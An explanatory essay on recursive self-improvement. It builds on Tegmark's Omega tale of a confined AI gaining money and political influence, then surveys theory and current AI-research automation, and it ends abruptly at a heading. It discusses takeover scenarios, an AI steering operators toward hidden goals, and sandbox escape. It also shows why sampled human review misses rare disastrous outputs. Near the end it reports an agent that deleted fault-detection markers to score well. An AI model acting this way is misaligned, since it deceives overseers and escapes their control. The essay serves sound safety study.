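# Recursive self-improvement and how a confined AI could rapidly gain economic and informational leverage

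## The scenario and the ideas behind it

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do more of the same work. In its extreme form, full automation, each system designs its successor without human help. Many writers expect the process to end in an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts, in its *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, describes this as a hypothesised event in which an AI goes quickly from a "relatively modest" level of capability to a superhuman one.

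The best-known account of what might follow is "The Tale of the Omega Team", the fictional opening of *Life 3.0* by Max Tegmark (2017), a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The magazine Nautilus reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the tale, an AI in a sealed computer room improves itself and earns money through online work. Its makers spend the money on more computing power, then on companies, and end up running the world.

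A confined AI has no open connection to the outside world, and its operators choose the channels for its inputs and outputs. It can still deliver useful work through those channels. That work can bring economic leverage, meaning money, computing power and paid labour that the system or its operators can direct. It can also bring informational leverage, an advantage from knowing, predicting or discovering what others cannot, or from shaping what others believe.

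### Training, running and computing power

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a cluster of computers feeds the model examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Language models train first on enormous quantities of text, then go through further rounds that reward useful behaviour. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes one such method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and computer code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers.

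Running a model is separate from training it. The weights usually stay fixed while the model handles new inputs, and every answer takes further computation. Operators can run as many copies at once as their chips allow, so a model no cleverer than a human expert may still do far more work in a day.

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation a set of chips can do in a given time. Developers divide it between training models, running them and testing research ideas. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an Inside Privacy article, summarises a survey by more than 100 experts, who attribute recent progress to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. Tegmark's AI starts with a fixed cluster and a fixed library, so only its algorithms can improve on the first day, and money matters later because it buys more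 compute.

An AI agent is a model inside a program that lets it act over many steps. The model proposes an action, such as running code, and the program carries it out and returns the result as a new input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished. Writing, testing and revising AI software for hours calls for an agent, but transcribing a single audio file doesn't. The difference matters in the story because a system that does only the simpler job is much easier to confine.

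### The Omega Team

The Omegas are a small research group inside a technology company that makes its money from narrower AI products. The chief executive picked them for talent and idealism, and they work in secret, convinced that somebody less idealistic will otherwise build general AI first. Their AI, Prometheus, is far behind people in many areas, including social skills, but they have pushed it to excel at programming AI systems. They reason that a system good at this can soon teach itself everything else.

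The team launches Prometheus at nine o'clock on a Friday morning. It has no internet connection and learns from a local copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia, the Library of Congress, Twitter and a selection from YouTube. It is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI, but so much faster that it does the equivalent of thousands of person-years of work within minutes. By ten o'clock it has completed its first redesign, which is a little better but still below human level. Version 5.0, finished by two in the afternoon, far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks.

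By nightfall the Omegas are ready to make money, and they begin with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a real online marketplace where people do small, highly structured jobs such as transcribing recordings or classifying images. Version 10.0 of Prometheus can do about half of the job categories acceptably, and for each one it writes a small program that does only that job. The Omegas run the programs on rented cloud servers and collect the pay through thousands of accounts they opened months earlier under fictitious names. They earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on server time, and they reinvest the money until income levels off at about $1 million a day, because suitable tasks run short and higher earnings would attract notice.

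The team rejects computer games, the obvious next product, because game software could carry Prometheus onto the internet. It chooses films instead, which seem safe. On Sunday morning Prometheus is still bad at making them. It watches a few hundred, at about a minute each, and learns to predict how audiences and reviewers will respond. That night the Omegas watch its first animated feature. Making it has used most of the day's Mechanical Turk profit on computing. Their streaming site opens the following Friday. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and passes $100 million a day after three months.

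The story then moves into physical industry. The Omegas build data centres through shell companies, whose staff do not know what the machines compute. Prometheus works out how to improve its own hardware, but the team will not let it control robotic factories. Instead, they hire scientists and engineers and give them Prometheus's research reports, pretending that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Within two years these engineers produce better computer hardware than any before it, which the Omegas keep for Prometheus. Meanwhile, start-ups in several countries bring out remarkable batteries, solar panels and drugs. A team of lawyers hides the fact that the start-ups share an owner.

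Politics comes last. Free news channels start within a year of the launch, first winning the public's trust and later using it to persuade. Parties that share a platform of seven slogans, including democracy, free trade and cuts in military spending, win landslides with candidates Prometheus has selected. The Humanitarian Alliance, an international body the companies set up to coordinate their charitable work, takes over one public service after another from shrinking states until it serves as a world government.

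In Tegmark's scenario, progress slows as the work moves outside the computer. The first redesign takes an hour and the first film a weekend, while better hardware takes up to two years and the news channels need about as long to earn the trust that they later use. Even with an extraordinarily capable AI, people have to read the reports, build the factories and change their minds. The plot also depends heavily on false identities, cover stories and hidden ownership, which keep customers, competitors and governments from reacting until it is too late for them to do much.

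### Who holds the leverage

The Omegas hold every account. They register with Mechanical Turk, rent the servers, own the shell companies, and handle the jobs they do not trust Prometheus with, such as buying advertisements and recruiting staff. The main system outputs only messages and documents, which go to a computer they control. The Omegas choose the aim and use the confined AI's labour, inventions and plans to gain power. Stronger confinement would not protect anybody else, since the danger comes from the operators, a handful of employees who end up governing a world whose people never knowingly chose them.

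An AI might also gain power through people who trust it. The operators would still sign every contract, but on the AI's recommendation and for reasons they could not check. Tegmark's tale moves toward this situation. Prometheus gives the Omegas a detailed growth plan in its first week. Later they treat it as a perfect oracle, and it tells them which politicians to show in a good light, whom to bribe and which candidates to groom. If Prometheus had aims of its own, it could pursue them through that advice without escaping its confinement. An auditor would find the same names on the same accounts either way, and the Omegas themselves might not be able to tell whether Prometheus was serving their aims or its own.

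The remaining possibility is that the AI acts for itself, pursuing its own goals against its operators' wishes and controlling resources directly. The Omegas confine Prometheus because they fear this, as they do not know how its goals will change as it redesigns itself. Impett, reviewing *Life 3.0* in *Prometheus Wired*, notes that Tegmark thinks Prometheus would inevitably escape its operators' control eventually. The book's chapter on the intelligence explosion treats the outcomes separately, under the headings "Totalitarianism" and "Prometheus Takes Over the World".

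Measurements of what AI can earn or invent matter to all of these cases. Evidence about whether an AI has goals that conflict with its operators' matters little where people simply use the system as a tool, but a great deal where they defer to it or lose control of it. People often fail to separate the cases and cite, for example, a finding about freelance income to support a claim about machine rebellion, when the finding supports only the claim that somebody could make money.

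### From Good to the present

The Omegas chose their strategy because they accepted an argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. Good had touched on the idea before he published the full argument. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early thinking about AI risk, records his view that intelligent machines might bring utopia or extermination and that it would be important to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good made the full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of that paper is about how to build the machine, which he expected to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He was eager to see it built, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early.

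Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", which could do the same in turn. The resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

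Given the definition, it is hard to deny that the machine could design a better one, as long as a better one is possible. The explosion also depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If each generation's gain were half the previous one's, improvement would continue forever, but the total would never reach twice the first gain. Good did not estimate how the gains would change. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, records his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but none did.

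The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge discussed Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "singularity" to mean the point at which superhuman intelligence appears, and he thought that progress without such intelligence would yield only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Prometheus starts out slightly worse than its programmers, whereas Good's machine is already superhuman when the explosion begins. The idea that a modest system could start the process owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined a "seed AI" as one designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky thought the most likely outcome was an extremely fast takeoff, in which a single seed AI would become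 superintelligent and then develop advanced technology as quickly as the physical world allowed. He also proposed a "controlled ascent" feature, which the Omegas do without, to save the system's state and halt it if improvement suddenly accelerated.

A year later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky gave a reason for starting small. Evolution built most of the human mind before general intelligence existed to help, whereas an AI project can use whatever intelligence the system already has, however primitive, to build the rest. A loop of self-improvement could start this way, but the argument doesn't settle whether it would speed up or peter out. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated that as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking, and called it an open problem.

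The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). His takeover scenario begins with an AI that depends on human programmers. As it grows more capable, it takes over more of the work of improving itself, and once it does most of that work, an intelligence explosion follows. The resulting system is "strongly superintelligent" and secretly plans how to achieve its own long-term goals. Tegmark's story, published three years later, keeps the explosion but has the human operators make the secret plan.

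Computer scientists had by then begun to treat the subject more formally. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) set out definitions, surveyed types of self-improving software, and analysed how the limits of computation might restrict it.

In 2026 AI companies commonly use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. As the Associated Press reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some apply it to any use of AI to help improve models, and others only to AI that does the whole job autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that the weaker kind has gone on for years, since programmers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic, a leading developer, says its model Claude does 26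 per cent of the company's model research, counting work in which Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Recursive self-improvement is therefore already happening under the broad definition, but the Omega story requires something much closer to the strict one.

Salvaggio instead questions the word "self". Prometheus redesigns itself as a single being might, but a present-day company has many copies of a trained model, the software around them, the training process and the staff who judge the results. Improving any of these may leave the others unchanged. He compares a fully closed loop to a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker, in which the output degrades into noise without fresh signal from outside. The comparison proves nothing by itself, but Tegmark does leave vague how Prometheus, alone in its room, can tell that a new version is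 better at anything beyond the tests it already has.

### A chain of five links

The Omega story is a thought experiment that shows how a set of events could fit together, but it provides no evidence that they would. Its plot depends on five links.

| Link | What happens in the story | How it could fail by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | Prometheus acquires skills from a stored copy of the web | Some skills need practice, feedback or facts that the copy lacks |
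| Improve | It redesigns itself several times in a day | Each gain takes more effort than the last |
| Earn | It does small online jobs, then makes films | Buyers reject the work, or pay less than it costs to produce |
| Reinvest | The Omegas buy server time, then build data centres | Markets run out of work at the old price, or chips and electricity arrive slowly |
| Gain influence | News channels and political campaigns change what people want | Audiences ignore them, or rivals and governments push back |

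A story in which every step succeeds tends to feel more probable than it is. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In reality, the chances would depend on one another. A system that improved very quickly would probably find it easier to earn money, and a strong step could make up for a weak one next to it.

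Even if one step in the chain fails, the others can still do harm. A company with rich investors can pay for better AI before its products earn a profit. A model that never improves can still do paid work, and its owner can spend the proceeds on lobbying. The full Omega story requires a loop in which earnings speed up improvement, and that happens only if money can buy whatever is limiting improvement. On its first Friday, before anyone has earned a dollar, Prometheus is already improving rapidly on the original cluster. Tegmark never says how much faster it improves once the money arrives.

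## What confinement leaves a system able to learn and sell

The operators of a confined system can limit its inputs and outputs separately. Prometheus's inputs, mostly its stored copy of the web, determine what it can learn, and its outputs determine what the Omegas can sell.

### Learning from a fixed library

On its first Friday, Prometheus reads all of Wikipedia and a few million books. That would teach a capable system much of what people have written down. But to surpass the people who wrote the books, it has to try new answers and find out which are right.

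A confined system can check its own answers in code and mathematics by running a program. A proof checker, for example, goes through each step of a formal proof and accepts or rejects it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and, within the same ten days, a "candidate framework for quantizing gravity". A sealed computer could confirm the proof and check the framework's mathematics, but it could not check whether gravity works that way.

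Checkable work can also become new training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a method in which an AI produces many mathematics problems and keeps only those whose answers check out, and the next model trains on them. This works because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Simulated games can also supply training data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours of training, and it needed no outside data because the rules describe the game completely.

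Most paid work, unlike chess, requires information from the outside world. Prices in a stored copy of the web soon go out of date, but an operator can easily bring in a file of fresh ones every morning without connecting the system to anything. Unwritten know-how is harder to supply. A technician who keeps a chip factory running knows a great deal that isn't in any manual, and somebody would have to record it before an AI could study it. Other physical facts, such as the effects of a new drug after ten years, can't be recorded yet because nobody has tested them.

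Simulation can replace some experiments when scientists know the rules that a system follows. But in *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes a hard limit that he calls computational irreducibility: for some systems, the only way to find out what the rules lead to is to work through them step by step. A fixed cluster can do only so much of this work, so a confined AI might need more computing power even for questions that it could, in principle, answer from the information it already has.

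### How much a mind could infer from little data

Yudkowsky has argued that a sufficiently powerful mind would need far less data than people suppose. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity has an average IQ of 140 and is in the position of the confined AI. People see stars brighten and dim in a pattern that transmits one bit, the information in a single yes or no, every second. After about a month and a half, the signals form a picture of some four million bits. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and physicists use the time between them to work out the laws of the universe shown in the pictures. The senders turn out to be rather stupid and extremely slow, and they never suspect how much the humans have understood.

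Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits how much a system can learn. On average, one new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. So *n* bits can narrow the field by a factor of at most 2ⁿ, and picking one theory out of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million). A webcam frame contains millions of bits. If they were all informative, a few frames would be more than enough to single out the laws of physics. But he adds that repeated information counts only once, and that a bit provides no information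 about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply by a computational physicist, emphasizes both conditions. Frames of a falling apple are very similar, so once an observer has worked out from the first twenty that the apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. The frames also contain hardly any evidence that all masses attract each other, which is the central idea in Newton's theory. Two apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple roughly ten billion times as hard. On camera the apples fall side by side, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction.

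Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Distinguishing Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's took centuries of observations of Mercury's orbit, and photographs of starlight passing the sun during an eclipse. The physicist who wrote the post also tricked readers by illustrating it with computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass. The software that made them used neither theory, so anyone who deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

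Some readers of the post defended Yudkowsky. One pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same force between everyday objects, so the apple isn't evidence for one over the other. This reader argued that Newton's theory seems like the natural default to people, but a mind that understood mathematics better might find Einstein's about as simple, and would then need no special evidence to take it seriously. The physicist found this very hard to believe, because Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write down.

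The two sides are partly arguing about different achievements. Yudkowsky wrote of having the right theory on a list, whereas the physicist asked for usable knowledge, which requires knowing which theory is right. Prometheus is much better placed than an AI with a webcam because its library already contains Cavendish's result and the records of Mercury's orbit. If Yudkowsky is right, Prometheus could learn far more from those records than people have. But it still could not answer questions that depend on an instrument nobody has built.

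Programs that search for physical laws have had some striking successes under favourable conditions. Tegmark and a student, Silviu-Marian Udrescu, generated data from 100 equations in a famous physics textbook, and their system recovered all 100, according to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything*. But this method guaranteed that there was a neat law to find, and the researchers had already chosen the quantities that mattered. Yudkowsky, evidently the author of a comment in the online discussion *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, objected similarly to an earlier program, whose designers had told it to look for conserved quantities in a situation that suited the search. He called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and refused to count it as support for his own claim.

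### Deriving relativity from the library of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. This comes close to a controlled version of Tegmark's sealed room. Hassabis suggested it as a test of general AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Chinese newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI Achieve 'Einstein-Style' Scientific Breakthroughs?") (Zhang [张], 2026). *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects such AI within two to three years.

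The scientific literature available in 1911 already included the results of elaborate experiments. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the earth moves through an "ether", the substance in which light waves supposedly travelled. Using an apparatus mounted on a stone slab floating in mercury, they split a beam of light, sent the halves in perpendicular directions and compared their travel times. They didn't find the effect they expected. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes two responses. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink, which would cancel the signal. Einstein proposed special relativity instead. They drew different conclusions from the same measurement, so a model trained on the old literature would have to do more than read the result correctly.

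Even a model that passed the test couldn't confirm that its theory was right. Astronomers first measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919, eight years after the cutoff. A sealed system could have written down Einstein's equations and predicted the bending, but somebody outside would have had to photograph the eclipse to check the prediction.

No model has come close to passing. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900 and told it about observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain. Asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons. Zhang reports that it mostly failed and imitated the language of its sources. The model description *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* shows how much help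 such training can give a model. Its developer started with 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of old text, then used reinforcement learning to make the model reason about the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and other findings that contradict nineteenth-century physics. Someone who knew the later physics had picked out the anomalies that mattered, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to find them among many puzzles that led nowhere.

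These failures are weak evidence about a modern AI in a sealed room, because the old-text models are poor at almost everything. There is little old text to train them on. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled 54 billion tokens for *A Language Model from 1913*, and the largest such model, presented in *Introducing talkie*, had 260 billion from before 1931. Leading models today train on trillions. Researchers can't avoid the shortage by telling a modern model to forget what came later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that this doesn't reliably remove the later knowledge. Some later knowledge also gets into the old collections, partly because historical documents often carry the wrong dates. One team's model, meant to stop at 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

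Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks more text wouldn't solve the problem. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides reasoning into three kinds, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction invents a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Einstein had too little data for induction, and he couldn't deduce his axioms because his deductions started from them. Zahavy concludes that language models could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but couldn't have come up with them, and suggests that models with a consistent internal simulation of the physical world might do better.

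His account of the history supports Yudkowsky's argument, since it means a mind did reach general relativity from scarce data. His claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of doing the same is harder to accept. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told Nature that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, although it mainly combined ideas already in the literature. He and his colleagues had less encouraging results in physics, where a model shown many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws learned a different, wrong law of gravity for each one. A wrong idea in mathematics soon leads to a failed proof, whereas the orbit model could predict well enough without finding the law.

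### The data bottleneck

Even AI companies that aren't confined run short of suitable data. Transformer estimates that they spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, in addition to their internal work. By some guesses, generating data uses about 20 per cent of their computing power. They wouldn't spend so much on outside data if the data they generate themselves could already meet all their needs.

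Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, expects AI to overcome the shortage quickly. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's driverless cars needed many orders of magnitude more, so learning can clearly be far more efficient. An AI that discovered an equally efficient way to learn could practise mostly on synthetic data and digital tasks. It would need only a small sample of human work to confirm that its skills carried over, and for a confined AI that sample might fit on a disk.

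Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks the shortage would slow the AI down before it got that far. Research requires skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, judging which questions are worth asking and running enormous computer clusters. Much of this knowledge isn't written down, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and described the job aloud, it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin, and the first attempt to use them would fail. He also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new approaches to AI. Tests have begun to examine whether AI can invent new training methods.

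Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. He says the work depends on scarce experts and that anyone who rushes it will "just produce slop". A closed system faces a circular problem, because it must already understand a messy real-world job to generate realistic practice in it, and it can't understand the job without data from it.

Both camps expect real experiments to take time, as does Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. An AI might have to wait 60 years, for example, to learn which medicines slow ageing. The camps disagree about how much an AI can learn before it needs the experiments. Davidson's case depends on a learning method that nobody has found yet, although the human brain shows that something like it can exist. Reed bases his case on frictions that companies already face, but enough effort might overcome each of them. A closed system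 would do best at programming and mathematics, where it can check its own work, and it could become much more capable in these narrow areas than it is more broadly.

Films are harder because Prometheus can't learn from its library whether its own film is good. Tegmark's ingenious solution is to use the library's thousands of human judgments of other films. In the version that Nautilus printed, Prometheus studies these along with the films, so it can use its predictions in place of an audience. But a predictor trained on existing films may be wrong about a new kind of film. If Prometheus keeps changing a film to raise its predicted score, it may end up exploiting the predictor's mistakes. The first independent evidence of the film's quality is the Omegas' laughter at its jokes on Sunday night.

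### What the operators can let out

Restricting a system's outputs makes it both safer and less useful. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an Oracle AI, which affects the world only by answering questions, and finds that even this narrow design "presents considerable challenges". Answers are useful because people act on them, which is also why bad answers can do harm. Operators could reduce the danger by allowing only yes-or-no answers. Each answer would then carry at most one bit, so 20 answers could pick out one option from about a million. That might be worth a lot to a company deciding which drug to test, but it is far too little information to deliver a product such as a film.

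The Omegas sort products by whether a customer's computer has to run code that Prometheus wrote. Transcripts and films don't require this, because the customer receives only text or a finished video file. To make transcripts, the Omegas run each Prometheus-built program inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a separate computer. Their virtual machine, called Pandora's Box, has no keyboard, screen or internet connection. It can take in one audio file and put out one text document. The code that draws the films also runs in such boxes.

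A game can't work like this, because it needs full access to the hardware of the player's computer. The Omegas also worry that a curious customer might take the code apart and find the box. Their caution is expensive, because they had expected to turn $1 million of computing into $250 million of game sales within a week, and to reach $10 billion before long with a series of games. They rule out other software for the same reasons, giving up a market that the story puts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

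Real enclosures for confining software, which engineers call sandboxes, have failed, though Tegmark compares the rules of the box to the laws of physics, which no amount of intelligence can break.

In Pandora's Box, the system also erases the box's entire memory after each recording and reinstalls the transcription program. This prevents the program from carrying a plan from one task to the next, but also from learning from its work. A human transcriber who spends a month with one client gets used to the speakers' accents and learns their colleagues' names, while the program has to start over with every recording. Wiping the memory would also rule out long projects, since an agent that works on something for days has to remember what it did earlier.

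Any learning has to happen in the main cluster instead, where Prometheus keeps writing better versions of the programs. If the Omegas brought rejected transcripts back to it, Prometheus could learn from the mistakes. But customers typically pay after about eight hours, so this feedback would be late, and each file the team carried in would slightly loosen the limit on inputs.

### The cost of checking

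Operators might want a person to check everything before it leaves confinement. Suppose ten reviewers are on duty around the clock, each checking 60 one-dollar tasks an hour. They would pass 10 × 60 × 24 = 14,400 tasks a day, worth $14,400. The Omegas earn about $1 million a day from such work. To check all of it at the same pace, they would need nearly 700 reviewers on duty at any time, or about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts, which would be hard for a small group trying to keep a secret. A minute is also too short to check a transcript unless the recording is very brief.

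The Omegas could instead have ten reviewers check a random sample, which would cover 1.44 per cent of a million tasks. If 100 of the day's outputs had a fault that a reviewer would recognise, the chance of finding at least one would be about 77 per cent (1 − 0.9856¹⁰⁰). If only one output had the fault, the reviewers would almost certainly miss it. Sampling measures ordinary quality well, but the Omegas built the box because they feared a single disastrous output.

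Films can earn far more than small tasks for the same amount of human review. The Omegas' streaming site sells 45-minute episodes for 49 cents each. A reviewer can watch an episode in 45 minutes, and if a million people then buy it, it brings in $490,000. In the same time, the reviewer could have approved $45 worth of small tasks. Films suit a confined producer because the operators can check each one once and sell it many times. Software is just as cheap to copy, but watching a program run doesn't reveal everything it might do later. Proofs need hardly any human checking because a proof checker can verify them, but the market for them is small.

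When each sale needs its own check, the number of reviewers limits income. An operator who halves the time spent checking each task can double daily income, while the harm from a missed failure may come much later or not at all. Operators therefore have a financial incentive to check less, and competition would strengthen it, since a rival that skipped the checks could charge less. The Omegas have no such rival and are terrified of a breakout, yet Tegmark doesn't describe anyone reading the transcripts before they go out to customers.

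## How AI systems improve AI systems, and how much they do so now

Prometheus finishes its first redesign in an hour, and Tegmark doesn't describe what it does in that time. A real AI company repeats a cycle of proposing a change, writing the code for it, running an experiment, judging the result and, if the change works, building it into the next system. A person or an AI can do each step, so a company that uses AI to improve AI may have handed over almost the whole cycle or only a small part of it.

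### Once round the loop

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if its training began with easy problems. She changes the program that feeds the model its examples. Training a full-sized model would cost too much to test a hunch, so she trains two small ones, one with the new order and one with the old. The model trained with the new order scores slightly higher. She then has to decide whether that was luck, whether the gain will hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether the change has made the model worse at something else. The change goes into a big training run, along with dozens of others, only after she has settled these questions.

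AI is now very good at the middle of this cycle. *When AI builds itself* describes a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Real training runs haven't sped up nearly as much, because the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The test also leaves out the start and end of the cycle, since people set the goal and a timer measures the result.

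To test models' judgment, Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a colleague had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each answer with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. But the researchers had picked these moments because the human had gone wrong. In another 127, where the human's next move was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 per cent of the time.

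Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. A score of 0 per cent matched the weak model's own performance, and 100 per cent matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and the judging step is hard largely because such failures are difficult to predict.

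When AI speeds up some steps of AI development, the remaining steps cause most of the delay. If a development cycle takes ten days and programming takes four of them, an AI that programs instantly shortens the cycle to six days, making it only about 1.7 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

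### What an AI can change about AI

An AI can improve its successor by several routes, which differ greatly in speed. The times below are rough.

| Route | What changes | Time for one turn | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | An agent's tools, instructions and memory | Hours or days | The ability of the model inside |
| Training methods | How a new model learns from its examples | Days for a small trial, months for a large model | Finding ideas that still work at full scale |
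| Data | The examples and practice problems | Days to months | Whether anyone can check the answers |
| Chip design | The circuits that do the calculation | A year or more | Factories, and the time they take |

New software around a model takes effect immediately, and the improved agent can start on the next change the same day. Better training methods take longer to have an effect but can produce much larger gains. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a method that halves the computation needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. These gains multiply, so ten separate improvements of 10 per cent each make training about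 2.6 times as efficient (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59).

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to improve both software and chip designs. The models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests pick out the ones that help. AlphaEvolve made one frequently used piece of Google's training code 23 per cent faster, but this cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by only 1 per cent because the rest of the training took as long as before. It also found a way to simplify a circuit in a future Google chip. Google could use the faster code immediately, but it could not use the simpler circuit until a factory made the chip. Prometheus faces a similar delay of up to two years for its improved hardware.

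### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small working example of the quickest route. It is named partly after the "Gödel machine", an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for most useful changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a program try out its changes and measured the results.

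The system starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A language model reads records of the parent's failures and suggests a new feature, which the parent adds to its own code. The resulting child attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

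After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents made rather ordinary changes. They learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, replace an exact piece of text, and write several solutions and choose the best. The archive helped because some of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only the top scorer would have discarded them.

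In a comparison run to test whether the process was recursive, the original agent did all of the editing and never received the improvements. Scores still rose, but by less, so some of the gain in the main run came from better agents being better at making agents, as Good's argument requires.

Every version of the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its weights unchanged, and no version could change the test problems or the rule for picking parents. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. With the model fixed, such a process can improve results only up to what the best use of that model would achieve. Newly trained models have since scored much higher on the same test. Anthropic reports that they have saturated SWE-bench, which means that their scores are close to 100 per cent or to the highest score that errors in the test allow.

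The researchers also asked the system to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have run tests that they hadn't. One agent removed the markers that the researchers' program used to detect the fault, and so got a top score without fixing anything. The researchers could see this because they had kept a record of every change. In a loop that runs thousands of times faster, as Prometheus's does, nobody could read such a record in time.

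### Why lines of code are a weak measure

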